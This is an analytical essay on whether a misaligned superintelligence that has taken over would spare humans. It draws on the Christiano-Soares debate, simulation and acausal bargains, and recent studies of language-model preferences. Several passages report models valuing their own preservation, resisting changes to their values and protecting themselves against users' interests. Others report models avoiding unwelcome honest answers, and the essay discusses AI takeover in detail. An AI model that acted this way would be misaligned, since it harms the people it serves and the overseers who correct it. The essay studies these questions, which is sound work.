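If an AI discounts the future at 1 per cent a year, postponing everything by a month reduces the value of its whole future by 1 − 1.01<sup>−1/12</sup>, or about 8 parts in 10,000. That is about 50 million times what the patient AI would lose from the same delay.

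| What the AI minds about delay | One week | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the galaxies lost | 4 in a trillion | 17 in a trillion | 2 in 10 billion |
| Discounts at 0.001% a year | 2 in 10 million | 8 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Discounts at 1% a year | 2 in 10,000 | 8 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

If an AI discounted the future even at a rate far too low to notice in human affairs, delay would be by far its largest loss from sparing people. Redwood Research accepts that a very small wish to keep people alive might not restrain an impatient AI. It adds that most kinds of impatience would also make an AI less interested in taking over, since much of the value would be gone by the time it had won. They would also make it more willing to accept a deal with people. Competition would make delay worse for patient AIs too, because a rival could use the lost month to get ahead.

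### Cheaper ways to keep people alive

An AI could keep people alive without keeping Earth as it is. Redwood Research ranks the options by price.

Preserving the planet, with its oceans, climate and wildlife, would take the most resources. Redwood Research expects even this to take less than a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach. The next most demanding option is to keep people in shelters while industry destroys the environment outside. The AI would avoid most of the delay that preserving the planet would cause, because it could let the oceans boil. It would also need far less energy, since most sunlight on Earth falls on sea, desert and forest rather than growing food.

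Scanning people's brains and keeping only digital copies would take the fewest resources. Redwood Research estimates that it would use perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources or less. The AI could store the scans and run them once it had plenty of computers. Redwood Research counts this as killing people unless they agree to it, or would agree if they thought it over.

An AI that could easily spare the resources to save Earth might still not do it. If it wanted only to avoid human extinction, it could use shelters or scans, which would take fewer resources, and it would have no reason to preserve the oceans. It would preserve Earth only if it cared about Earth, or cared that people wanted to keep living there.

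The options might also require more resources by the time people needed them. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagines an AI willing to pay a dollar for a person's survival. If machines were rapidly dismantling the planet, people could no longer count on finding air, food and a protected place to live. Somebody would have to manufacture these, and a dollar might not be enough. Suppose the AI's industry doubled every month and it diverted 1 per cent of its machines, once, to build shelters. That would set its expansion back by about ten hours. A patient AI would hardly notice the delay, but an impatient one might refuse to accept it.

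### Bernard Arnault and the 77 dollars

Yudkowsky wrote his 2024 essay against people who thought superintelligence would be safe because leaving humans alone would take so little of its resources. Some supporters of building AI as quickly as possible had argued that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky replied that 4.5 parts in ten billion of the 170 billion dollars held by Arnault, the billionaire from his cookie example, was about 77 dollars, and that Arnault wouldn't send you that much just because you asked, even though he would hardly miss it.

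Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on Arnault being unusually mean, and it allows that he might spend 77 dollars on a whim. If Arnault bought a very expensive cookie, his wanting to buy it would explain the purchase much better than his wealth would. Even if he gave away 77 dollars at a time at random, he would run out of money after about 2 billion gifts, and there are many more things than that on which he could spend it. Similarly, an AI that left a gap in its swarm would have slightly less energy for everything it wanted. It would need a reason to leave the gap other than the size of the solar system.

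Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want to keep people alive, the solar system wouldn't need to be large, since human bodies need so little of the sunlight that falls on Earth alone. This slightly overstates the point, because a larger solar system, though it can't make an AI care about people, reduces how much the AI would have to care in order to spare them. An AI confined to Earth would give up a large share of its resources by leaving people the planet, and a slight wish to spare them might not outweigh that. An AI with the whole Sun would give up a much smaller share, so a much weaker wish could be enough.

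Readers of the essay objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around 100 million dollars, more than a million times the sum in the example, so it would have been correct to predict that such a rich man would spare a little for poorer people. Another reader recalled that an earlier version of the argument used Bill Gates and answered this objection by saying that Gates gives away a great deal, but to causes he has chosen. That answer is fair, because Arnault's donations are evidence that a rich agent will pay for some of its minor wishes, but not that a stranger's survival will be among them.

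Another objection is that Arnault has to refuse because so many people could ask. Giving 77 dollars to everyone alive would cost more than three times his fortune. But humanity would ask a superintelligence for only one Earth. The commenter thinks Arnault would probably pay 77 dollars to save a harmless alien species from extinction.

The writer Gwern Branwen answered this in the voice of a future AI called GPT-100. It says that if it gave humans an Earth, every GPT-99 would want one too, and so would every GPT-98. It asks why humans deserve one more than those models do, and adds that people did little to preserve the Neanderthals or the many other species they drove to extinction. Other readers replied that humans would be special to an AI as the species that made AI possible. Humans also already exist, so an AI would have to decide what happens to them, whereas it might never think of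 most of the other uses for its resources.

These replies make it more plausible that humans would be among an AI's minor wishes, but they don't show that an AI would have such wishes. Arnault's ancestors evolved among people whose help they needed, and he grew up in a society that admires generosity, but an AI would have a different history.

Christiano's reply relies more on how societies spend money than on any one rich man. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about 100 dollars, and he thinks most human societies would spend much more than that on all sorts of aims, from protecting the environment to respecting gods they doubt exist. If an AI would gain so little by killing people, even a very weak preference for or against them would matter more than the resources.

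The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly talking about different AIs. Christiano describes an AI with at least a weak preference about what happens to people, wherever that preference might come from, while Yudkowsky describes one with no such preference.

Suppose an AI valued the survival of everyone alive, on Earth as it is now, at one millionth of everything it could hope to gain. If its only objection to delay were the galaxies it would lose, it would be willing to delay its expansion by about 5,000 years. If it discounted future gains at 1 per cent a year, it would wait about 53 minutes. That much care would easily save Earth in the first case but would probably fail in the second, unless a shelter or a scan satisfied the AI and required no more than it was willing to give up.

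Someone might still hope that an AI that gave people no weight at all would leave them alone if it gave up little by doing so. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that killing people has drawbacks too, since they would resist. The United States could easily conquer Costa Rica, but it doesn't, because it would lose more than it gained. If an AI had almost nothing to gain from people's deaths, almost any resistance could make killing them not worthwhile.

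This may well be true while people can still fight back, but the argument is much weaker after a takeover. An AI in full control could kill people without attacking them. If it built its factories and its swarm in the most efficient way, people would die from the heat or the dark. Sparing them would take extra work, such as moving industry off the planet early and maintaining the gap in the swarm that lets sunlight reach Earth.

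Ord estimates that each second of delay makes thousands of stars permanently unreachable. An AI that cared even slightly about people could treat that loss as negligible compared with the total number of stars it could still reach, but an AI indifferent to people would have no reason to accept any loss for their sake.

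## Would an AI care about humans even slightly?

Keeping people alive would take so small a share of a superintelligence's resources that even a very weak wish to do so might be enough, at least if the AI was patient. In the comments on one of Soares's essays in 2023, Christiano and Soares argued about whether an AI would have even a weak wish to keep people alive.

Slight care means giving a tiny but real weight to what existing humans want. Christiano calls it "kindness" and measures it by the share of resources an agent would spend helping weak creatures get what they want. Soares prefers "pseudokindness" because he thinks the ordinary word has too many other associations. In his terms, an agent that would spend a millionth of its resources this way is "micro-pseudokind", and one that would spend a trillionth is "pico-pseudokind".

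Christiano means the kind of care a person could have for actual cows and what they want. This differs from liking how cows look in a field, since someone who only likes the look might be just as happy with prettier mechanical ones. Christiano also sets aside spite, since an AI that wanted people to suffer or die would be a different problem.

### The case for a trace of kindness

Christiano argues from humans, the only clever species we can observe. Humans have power over nearly every other animal, and he thinks they collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on what weak creatures want, though little of it goes to cows. A millionth of the world's yearly output is about 100 million dollars, and governments and charities spend far more than that on wildlife and animal welfare. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90 per cent sure that an AI would spend less than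 a trillionth of its resources this way. He finds it striking that anyone could be so confident that AIs will be a million times less kind than humans.

He also argues that messy preferences make some kindness likely. If an AI had a thousand separate wishes, each with a one in 500 chance of being a wish to help weak creatures, there would be about an 86 per cent chance of at least one such wish. Yudkowsky and Soares reason similarly when they argue that an AI with many goals will probably have an insatiable one. But the calculation assumes that the wishes are independent. If a single feature of the AI's training decided whether any of them were kind, a thousand wishes would give people no better chance than one.

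Training would also do little to remove such a small concern. It strengthens whatever raises an AI's score, and a concern that used a trillionth of the AI's effort would lower the score by far too little to matter. Christiano suggests the concern could arise in the first place because developers train AIs to imitate the writing of humans, who are known to be kind, and reward AIs for doing things people like. These pressures seem to him at least as likely to produce kindness as the ones that produced it in humans.

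### Is human kindness a fluke?

One species is a very small sample, but Christiano replies that the opposing view rests on a guess about which minds are likely to exist, and that one real case is better evidence than a guess nobody knows how to make well. He also considers whether humans ask about kindness only because they happen to be kind, like the Texan who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. People who like art might make this mistake if they expected AIs to like art too. He thinks kindness is different because any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind, even if the species wasn't kind itself.

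Another objection is that kindness is an evolutionary accident. Humans evolved to care for babies and relatives, and that care spread to others by mistake. Christiano answers that people can easily tell relatives from strangers and still care a little about strangers. He also sees no reason why only evolution's accidents should lead to kindness, since training an AI will produce accidents too.

Yudkowsky has a longer list of things that made humans kind. Humans needed to trade favours, for example, weren't clever enough to track them exactly, and used empathy to predict one another. As Christiano understands him, Yudkowsky concludes that aliens might have a 5 per cent chance of being kind and AIs almost none. Christiano thinks a long list supports the opposite conclusion, because some of the items, or similar ones, would probably apply to another kind of mind too.

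Which of them is right depends on how the causes combine. Suppose there are ten independent causes, and each has an even chance of being present in an AI. The chance that the AI has a trace of kindness is 1,023 in 1,024 if any one cause is enough, but only one in 1,024 if all ten are needed. Christiano thinks the causes on Yudkowsky's list add up, which seems more plausible for a trace of kindness than for the full human version.

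Soares has argued separately that niceness is unnatural for a mind. Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances, but a reputation for honesty or a mind that others found easy to read could have done the same. People may feel pain at other people's pain because they use the same mental machinery to understand themselves and others. An AI built differently might understand people very well without feeling any such pain. This is a good argument against expecting an AI to be as kind as a person, but a weaker one against expecting any kindness at all.

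Soares also thinks that an AI might lose its kindness as it sorts out its conflicting wishes. It might notice that it is nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera, and resolve the inconsistency by dropping the niceness. Soares compares this to a person who loves sneering at opponents, feels a faint doubt about it, and eventually gives it up. But in that example the person ends up acting on the weaker feeling, so reflection could strengthen a trace of kindness as well as destroy it. An AI that cared a little at the start would also have some reason to change itself in ways that kept the care.

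One objection Christiano finds compelling is that evolution shaped human feelings before people were clever enough to work out exactly when helping others benefited them. If evolution had kept shaping those feelings afterwards, it might have removed people's kindness. Developers keep training AIs as they become clever, so training might remove an AI's kindness. Christiano replies that this would happen only if kindness lowered the AI's score, but he agrees that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would eventually stop being kind.

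Training would seldom penalise an AI for kindness when it answers customers' questions, but might do so often when it practises winning price wars or battles. Even a slight concern for others might be trained away there, because training acts on particular choices. An AI that would give only a trillionth of the universe to the weak might still spare a beaten rival in one exercise out of a hundred, and training would penalise it each time.

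### What would count as caring?

Soares concedes that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, there is a decent chance that people alive today would have an enjoyable future. In the discussion below *But why would the AI kill us?*, he also calls it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he doesn't think that would usually help the humans who exist. In the post itself, he says that making an AI care a little, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it.

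"Satisfying people's preferences" could mean many things. An AI might grant everyone's wishes, up to some limit on energy and matter, and all but the most careful and conscientious people might ruin themselves with what they wished for. Soares also asks whether such an AI would let a baby grow up. A baby wants milk and comfort and has never wished to become an adult, so an AI that gave it exactly what it wanted might keep it a baby forever.

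Soares's other reason is that the AI would probably prefer something close to what people want over what they actually want. He says he might pay five dollars to give all the fish what they want, but not if he could spend the same five dollars turning them into creatures that understood friendship. He guesses that humans who met a young alien species would teach it about friendship instead of fulfilling its desires. He therefore doubts that humans are even micro-pseudokind.

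Sparing people looks like a small sacrifice when the alternative is to use their planet for something unrelated, such as calculating pi. But an AI that set aside a trillionth of its resources for people might find that improved people gave it more satisfaction for the same resources. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page from the online companion to their book, where they note that even people who love nature might edit out the mosquitoes that kill children. They also imagine an AI that counts every animal as a person and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that far outnumber us.

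Christiano thinks this misrepresents how helping usually works. Someone who tries to help creatures and finds that they hate the help will normally try something else. He grants that some utilitarians, who want to produce as much welfare as possible, might "help" people in ways most people would consider as bad as murder, but he thinks they are unusual. Respect for others usually includes letting them run their own lives. Another participant added that anyone afraid of getting an alien's wishes wrong could leave the alien alone.

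Soares replied that he was worried about creatures with inconsistent preferences, which might agree to every step of a process and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. He suggested that teenagers might permanently commit themselves to a foolish philosophy if they could. Christiano answered that a bad outcome of this kind need not be as bad as death.

Christiano has the better argument on the narrow question of survival. People's wish not to die is one of their simplest and strongest preferences, and almost any way of working out what they want would include it. Soares moved a little in this direction during the exchange, coming to think there was at least a one in a thousand chance that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and "warp them in some direction it prefers" instead of killing them.

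But an AI that cared about humanity in general might not care about the particular people who were alive. One participant in the exchange expects that, after enough thought, he might see no reason to favour existing minds over better ones that could exist. He compares this with how people stopped caring what the gods wanted once they no longer believed in them. Christiano doubts that humans would, on reflection, give up 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures. An AI might reason differently, and its concern for minds in general would then be a reason to replace us with better ones.

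Soares's and Christiano's estimates are closer than their tone suggests. Soares isn't sure he would put more than 90 per cent on his view that people would end up dead. Christiano writes that he could see the chance of an AI caring a little falling to 50 per cent, but not to 10 per cent.

### The chimpanzees' position

In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare people under a superintelligence to chimpanzees. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered even though many people care about them and try to protect them. The people who destroy chimpanzees' habitat do it for land and wood, not out of hatred. They are indifferent to chimpanzees or care more about other things. They already have other land, but they can use the chimpanzees' land as well.

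The comparison with chimpanzees shows that real concern can fail to protect a weak species, but it is less worrying once we compare the gains. A farmer who clears a forest may gain much of a year's income. Christiano argues that people don't kill weak creatures for arbitrarily small gains, and a patient superintelligence might gain less than a billionth of its resources by destroying the Earth. A billionth of the world's yearly output is about 100,000 dollars. If that were enough to protect every chimpanzee's habitat, some charity would already have paid it.

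The people who love chimpanzees are also mostly not the ones clearing the forests, and they have limited power to stop those who are. A single superintelligence that cared slightly about humans would itself decide both whether to protect them and whether to take the resources they need. If many AIs shared control and only a few of them cared, humans would be in a position much more like that of the chimpanzees, and their survival might depend on whether the caring AIs could pay or force the others to leave them alone.

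Soares also argues that humans who decided to preserve the natural world might still change it deeply, for example to stop wild animals from suffering. An AI that preserved humanity in the same way might keep an altered imitation of it, which he would count as killing us.

### What language models choose

Christiano and Soares argue partly about minds in general, but companies are building language models, and researchers have begun to measure what these models prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders because models often favour whichever option comes first.

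They then gave each outcome *x* an average value μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), to allow for inconsistent answers. In their formula, the probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ<sup>2</sup>(*x*) + σ<sup>2</sup>(*y*))),

where Φ converts the difference into a probability, which is one half if the two averages are equal. The choices of larger models fitted this formula better. The largest models went round in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in less than 1 per cent of the sets of three that the researchers sampled.

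To compare how a model valued lives in different countries, they fitted a curve of the form *a* ln(*N*) + *b* to the value it placed on saving *N* people from each country. They concluded that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Such ratios can make a mild preference look extreme. If two countries have the same *a*, the number of lives in the first that equals one life in the second is e<sup>(*b*<sub>2</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>)/*a*</sup>. A gap of 2.3 between the two values of *b* gives a ratio of ten when *a* is 1 and a hundred when *a* is one half. The ratio grows as the model distinguishes less between saving one person and saving many. The researchers also asked which "implied state of the world" the model preferred, and a patient's survival might imply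 something about the healthcare in that country. When a critic reworded the question, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker.

The larger models in the study tended to reject outcomes that gave AIs power by force. They were also more opposed than the smaller models to future changes in their values. Whether that would help or harm people depends on how kind the values are. The Center for AI Safety, where most of the researchers worked, has since applied the exchange-rate method to newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

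In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such preferences depend on what a model is doing. They had five models make over 1.2 million choices, some with no context and others while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of preferences hardly changed, but for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across contexts was about 2.5 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur when it was writing a school essay, for two when it was writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

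These swings matter a great deal for whether models would treat people fairly, but much less for whether an AI would care about humans even slightly. A model that valued its own preservation as much as two human lives, or even a thousand, would still give human life far more than a trillionth of its concern. The more serious doubt is whether the model's answers describe anything that would guide its actions.

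In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models. They first measured which outcomes each model preferred, mostly lives saved in various groups. They then asked the model to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. Other models judged pairs of texts without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

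| Difference between the two sets of instructions | How often the judges preferred the text from the first |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The models could clearly write better when something prompted them to, but they didn't do so for the chance to bring about an outcome they preferred. They wrote worse for harmful causes, which might be a sign of concern for people, but developers had probably trained the models to avoid the causes the researchers chose. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional, so the experiment can't show how they would act if lives really depended on their work.

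In another experiment, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026, *AI Revealed Preferences*) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. The models preferred questions where they could be very helpful and questions from people who sounded distressed. They avoided questions that might lead to harm, and strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the person wouldn't want to hear. This last effect was 310 points on a chess-style rating scale, which means a model would choose an otherwise equal question without an unwelcome answer about 86 per cent of the time.

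Both sides of the debate can cite these results. The models had acquired preferences that their training doesn't easily explain, such as a dislike of tedious work, even though developers often reward them for doing it. That fits Christiano's picture of messy minds with many wishes. But the models' reluctance to give unwelcome answers is a good example of what Soares fears. Developers wanted models to help people, and the models came to prefer something close to helping that is often worse for the person.

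Anthropic also studies its own models' preferences. The reports it publishes with new Claude models cover five features of tasks, including how helpful, harmful or urgent they are, according to Wang and colleagues. Trhlik and colleagues note that in one of these reports, the model's choices changed substantially depending on who was asking and how, though the test was narrow.

A model's stated intentions can also differ from its conduct. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in 142 scenarios in which a simulated user left them a decision about themselves, such as whether to hand their work to a replacement. Across 15 models, the agents sometimes promised to take a step that they never took, and they protected themselves against the user's interests in 26.4 per cent of trials. That rate was 64 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but 4 per cent for its later Gemini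 4 Argon, so models from the same developer can differ greatly.

### From today's models to a superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* against assuming that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is 95 per cent nice. Today an AI that cares about people and an AI that cares only about their approval have nearly the same reasons to be helpful, because developers can retrain or replace either one. The two would behave most differently if neither needed anyone's approval, and no experiment can yet create that situation.

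A superintelligence would also have far more options. A present-day model that likes pleasant conversations can have them only by talking to people, but a superintelligence with the same preference could build something more pleasant to talk to. The systems in these experiments are also only predecessors of any superintelligence, which would have gone through much more training and perhaps rewritten parts of itself.

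For the same reasons, unpleasant findings such as GPT-4o's apparent selfishness are also weak evidence about what a much later system would do with the Earth. The experiments are somewhat better evidence about whether the standard picture of an indifferent AI fits the systems people are building. Models that learn from human writing and then from human approval do favour saving lives and avoiding harm, at least in their choices. That should raise our estimate of the chance that a later system developed from them would care slightly about humans, even if its developers mostly failed to align it.

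Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would adopt a preference just because it appears in its training text. They suspect that picking up preferences from one's surroundings is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure. They also point out that an AI that adopted everything it read about would care about Hell as much as Heaven. But developers reward helpfulness and concern for people much more than cruelty.

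Another writer argues that humans learned to care for one another well only because the people they cared for could object. Over thousands of years, those who suffered from clumsy or domineering kindness pushed back, and others learned from their complaints. People can still push back against AIs by noticing when a model flatters them instead of helping, and then retraining it. After an AI takeover, they could still complain, but the AI would change its behaviour only if its idea of kindness already included listening to them.

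## Could other powerful beings give it a reason to spare humans?

An AI that placed no value on people might still spare them if someone else would reward it. After a takeover, nobody on Earth could offer a reward, so it would have to come from beings the AI had not yet met or would never meet. This sounds far-fetched, and much of it depends on unsettled questions in philosophy. But a patient AI would give up very little by sparing people, and in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argues that even unusual reasons to cooperate could therefore be strong enough. Soares finds most of these reasons implausible.

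### Aliens who might pay for people

Suppose an AI from Earth spreads through space for a few hundred million years and then meets a civilisation that evolved around another star. These aliens pity species that lost their planets to their own machines, so they offer the AI a star in exchange for any humans it has kept. An AI that foresaw such an offer would have a reason to keep some humans.

This is ordinary trade, but it needs aliens who want humans in particular. One reader of Redwood Research's notes gave only a 5 to 10 per cent chance that trade with aliens, in person or at a distance, would lead an AI to spare humans. The reader thought that a fair number of aliens would have to be kind in a very specific way: they would have to be sad that humans were gone, even if a trillion happy beings lived elsewhere.

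The AI might also not need to keep anyone alive. Soares thinks it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell those instead. A stored brain-state takes up almost no room and can't build a rival AI. Living people would be worth more only to buyers who thought that someone revived from a brain-state wasn't the same person, and the AI would have to guess, long before meeting any, whether such buyers existed.

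### An AI that suspects a test

Suppose an AI that has just seized control wonders whether it is inside a simulation, a computer imitation of the world so detailed that a mind inside can't tell it from the real one. The people running the simulation could be the descendants of humans who kept control of their own AIs. They want to see how this AI treats the people in its power, and they will reward it outside the simulation if it treats them well. An AI in the real world would see the same things, so it might treat people well in case it is being tested.

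Let *p* be the probability that the AI is in a simulation of this kind, *R* the reward and *c* the cost of sparing people, with *R* and *c* both measured as shares of all the resources the AI could ever have. The AI should spare people if

*p* × *R* > *c*.

Suppose an AI would lose one billionth of all resources by sparing people, which is about what a patient AI would lose by waiting five years. If it has a one in a thousand chance of being rewarded with one hundred-thousandth of all resources, its expected reward is one hundred-millionth. That is ten times the loss, so the AI should spare people. The table gives rewards and losses in billionths of all resources.

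| Case | Probability | Reward | Expected reward | Cost | Spare people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| Simulation less likely | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 | No |
| Smaller reward | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | No |
| AI discounts at 1% a year and loses a month | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 800,000 | No |

With the other starting figures unchanged, sparing humans stops being worthwhile for the AI if the probability falls below one in 10,000, the reward falls below a millionth of all resources, or the share it gives up to spare them rises above one hundred-millionth. The impatient AI in the last row would need a reward of about four-fifths of all resources.

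The rule also assumes that nobody is running simulations that reward the opposite. If the AI thought it equally likely that a simulator would reward it equally for ignoring people and expanding as fast as possible, the two rewards would cancel out, and sparing humans would only leave it with fewer resources. Soares sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being nice to humans.

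### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi (2024) makes the fullest case for this hope in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson and notes that it appears briefly in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He proposes that if humans build a superintelligence that shares their goals, they should spend a small part of their resources simulating civilisations that are about to build advanced AI.

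When a misaligned AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators watch what it does. To pass their test, it must stop anyone from building a dangerous rival but otherwise leave people alone. It must also rewrite its own code so that it can never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it fails, it gets at most a server to run on.

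A misaligned AI in the real world would give up one planet by following these rules. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, the offer is worth taking when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above one in eleven. As it spread across the galaxy, it would grow more confident that its world was real, because few simulators would bother to imitate so much space. But by then it would already have made itself unable to harm people.

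Matolcsi replies to Soares that an AI about to take over Earth should ask who would want to simulate that moment. Humanity's descendants are an obvious candidate, because some people alive today are afraid of AI and would want to reward mercy. One commenter asks whether people should then be kind to crows, in case a civilisation descended from crows is running the simulation. Matolcsi answers that no crow 50 million years ago worried about losing a war with the primates or wanted to reward them for mercy.

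The argument works only if the AI takes it seriously, and some people have written to future AIs. *Message to Any Future AI* suggests leaving them messages that make them wonder whether they are in a many-level simulation that tests their benevolence. Matolcsi also wrote his essay partly as evidence for an AI to find. He accepts that an AI might dismiss the argument and prefer a real planet to a promise from simulators it has never seen. One commenter objected that people are confused about such puzzles and assume that an AI would be too.

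A victorious AI could also run simulations, so its younger self, wondering who might be simulating it, would have to consider a future version of itself as well as humanity's descendants. Matolcsi replies that the simulations would take few resources compared with the rewards. Some humans would give up ten planets to save one Earth, but an AI that valued every planet equally would not, so he thinks it would have trouble offering larger rewards than they would.

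### Bargains between strangers

Two lighthouse keepers live on separate islands with no boat or radio. Each has a relative buried on the other's island, and they know each other's characters extremely well. Each tends the grave on his own island because he predicts that the other will do the same if, and only if, he expects the favor to be returned. Neither ever finds out whether he was right. Philosophers call this acausal trade because neither keeper's actions affect the other.

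An AI and a group of humans might make a similar bargain from different worlds. The other world could be a very distant part of an infinite universe or another branch of our own. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a chance event happens in some branch. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, an appeal to a future AI, describes a deal in which, roughly, humans in a branch where no such AI took over would make paperclips if they predicted that the AI in this branch would treat its humans well.

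Matolcsi's simulations are one way of making that prediction, but they matter less than they seem to. Suppose that out of 100 similar civilisations, ten keep control of their AIs and 90 lose it. If each of the ten runs 90 simulations and gives ten planets to each simulated AI that spares humans, an AI that has just taken over has a 10 in 11 chance of being in a simulation. If each runs only one simulation and gives 900 planets, the chance is 1 in 10. Either way, the AI's expected reward for sparing humans is 100 times its expected loss, because the successful civilisations offer 9,000 planets in total and the 90 real AIs would give up one each.

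For this reason, Soares argues that the number of simulations makes no difference. Matolcsi agrees for an AI that thinks in terms of totals. But many people believe that an agent should consider only what its own choice will cause, a view called causal decision theory. An AI that held this view would ignore a bargain with another world, but it might still behave well if it thought it was probably in a simulation. Matolcsi wants an offer that would appeal to both kinds of AI.

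Timing is another difficulty. Each party must be able to predict the other, and an AI would be worst at this during and just after its takeover, when it would lose the most by sparing people. A commenter on Matolcsi's essay pointed out that if humans elsewhere knew that an AI's early choices couldn't depend on theirs, they would have no reason to reward it for those choices.

### Agents who reason alike

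An agent might cooperate with others without predicting any specific one of them. Suppose you and an exact copy of you are in separate rooms. Each of you can keep a planet or give it up so that the other gets something they value as much as three planets. Your choice can't affect your copy's, but you both think the same way, so if you give up your planet, your copy almost certainly will too. You would each be two planets better off than if you had both kept your planets.

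The match doesn't have to be perfect. Giving up the planet is worthwhile if it raises your estimate of the probability that the other will help by more than one third, since an added one-in-three chance of getting three planets is worth one planet on average. In a large enough universe, many agents might reason in roughly the same way, and each could choose to do a little to promote what the others value. Researchers call this evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL.

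Christiano thinks that evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) would be enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters a lot to any evolved civilisation, including that civilisation's survival. Soares replied that ECL had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. For ECL to help people on Earth, some distant agents would have to be powerful, care about creatures like us and reason enough like the AI that its choice was evidence about theirs. An AI that accepted causal decision theory would reject the argument, because its choice would not cause theirs.

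### Somebody has to pay

In all these cases, another party has to give up something it could have used. Matolcsi acknowledges this and calls the word "bamboozle" in his title a misnomer, since there is no trick. Successful humans would give up ten planets, which they could have filled with happy people, to save one planet in another world. He accepts that this is a bad deal for anyone who wants to maximize total happiness. He would still make the trade because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

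Soares doubts the successful humans would spend their resources like this. Once they were safe, they might feel less strongly about people who weren't. Matolcsi wanted to prevent that by making a promise now, but a commenter compared it to a child's promise to spend all his money on comic books when he grew up. Matolcsi answered that a child who promised to spend one hundred-millionth of his future wealth on action figures would probably keep his word. He also thinks a small group of donors would be enough, as long as people in the future were free to disagree.

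Even generous donors would have other causes. Soares points out that survivors would also have trouble working out what had killed the others and what it wanted, since one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi thinks survivors could get a good enough idea by simulating the development of many AIs. Other AIs might also bid for the same planet. One in another branch might offer to make paperclips on its last two planets if this AI filled its last planet with staples.

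### How rare are the worlds where humans succeed?

The bargain depends on the share of relevant worlds in which humans kept control. This share, *s*, replaces *p* in the rule. With the earlier figures for what the AI would receive and give up, *s* must be at least about one in 10,000. If keeping control in a world like ours took 13 lucky coin flips, humans would succeed in about one branch in 8,000, which is enough. If it took 14, they would succeed in too few branches. Even if the survivors gave away everything they had, the limit would be about 30 flips.

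Soares used the example of 75 flips, which would leave about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> failed branches for each successful one. He argued that the survivors would then struggle to buy a single star for the others. Putting humanity's chance of success at 20 per cent doesn't answer this argument, because that number may only describe how little we know. The outcome could already be nearly certain, with almost every branch going the same way.

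Matolcsi thinks the world is more chaotic than that. For instance, a war could halt chip production, or an important researcher could fall ill. He and Greenblatt also argued that the size of Soares's own contribution depended on chance events, starting with his conception, so if chance could hardly change the outcome, neither could his work. Soares replied that he had never meant 75 as an estimate. He agreed that going back 50 years would make success in some branches much more likely, because different people would have been born.

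But people in a branch that split off so long ago might not think of us as themselves, and would have many other doomed populations to consider. Greenblatt instead suggests relying on a wide range of species that, before they built advanced AI, didn't know whether they would succeed. They could treat the arrangement as insurance, with those that succeeded using some of their resources to help those that failed. Soares thinks the successful species would have to give up a lot, because a problem too hard for humans would probably defeat many similar species too.

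Matolcsi then proposed a bet, and Soares conceded two points as they settled the terms. He had argued that survivors would waste resources simulating civilisations that never existed, but he now accepted that they could instead watch for real young species in their own territory. He also accepted that an AI should take the offer anyway if the simulations were convincing enough. He still thinks the plan amounts to selling people to aliens. The aliens could give an AI one star in exchange for its makers and give the makers another, instead of hiding and giving the AI two stars for leaving one to its makers.

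The concession makes these bargains harder to dismiss, but Soares thinks the result would more likely be weird than nice, because aliens would often buy humans on a whim rather than to honour an agreement. The reader of Redwood Research's notes gave only a 1 per cent chance that a trade with successful branches of humanity would motivate an AI to keep people alive.

### What the bargains could buy

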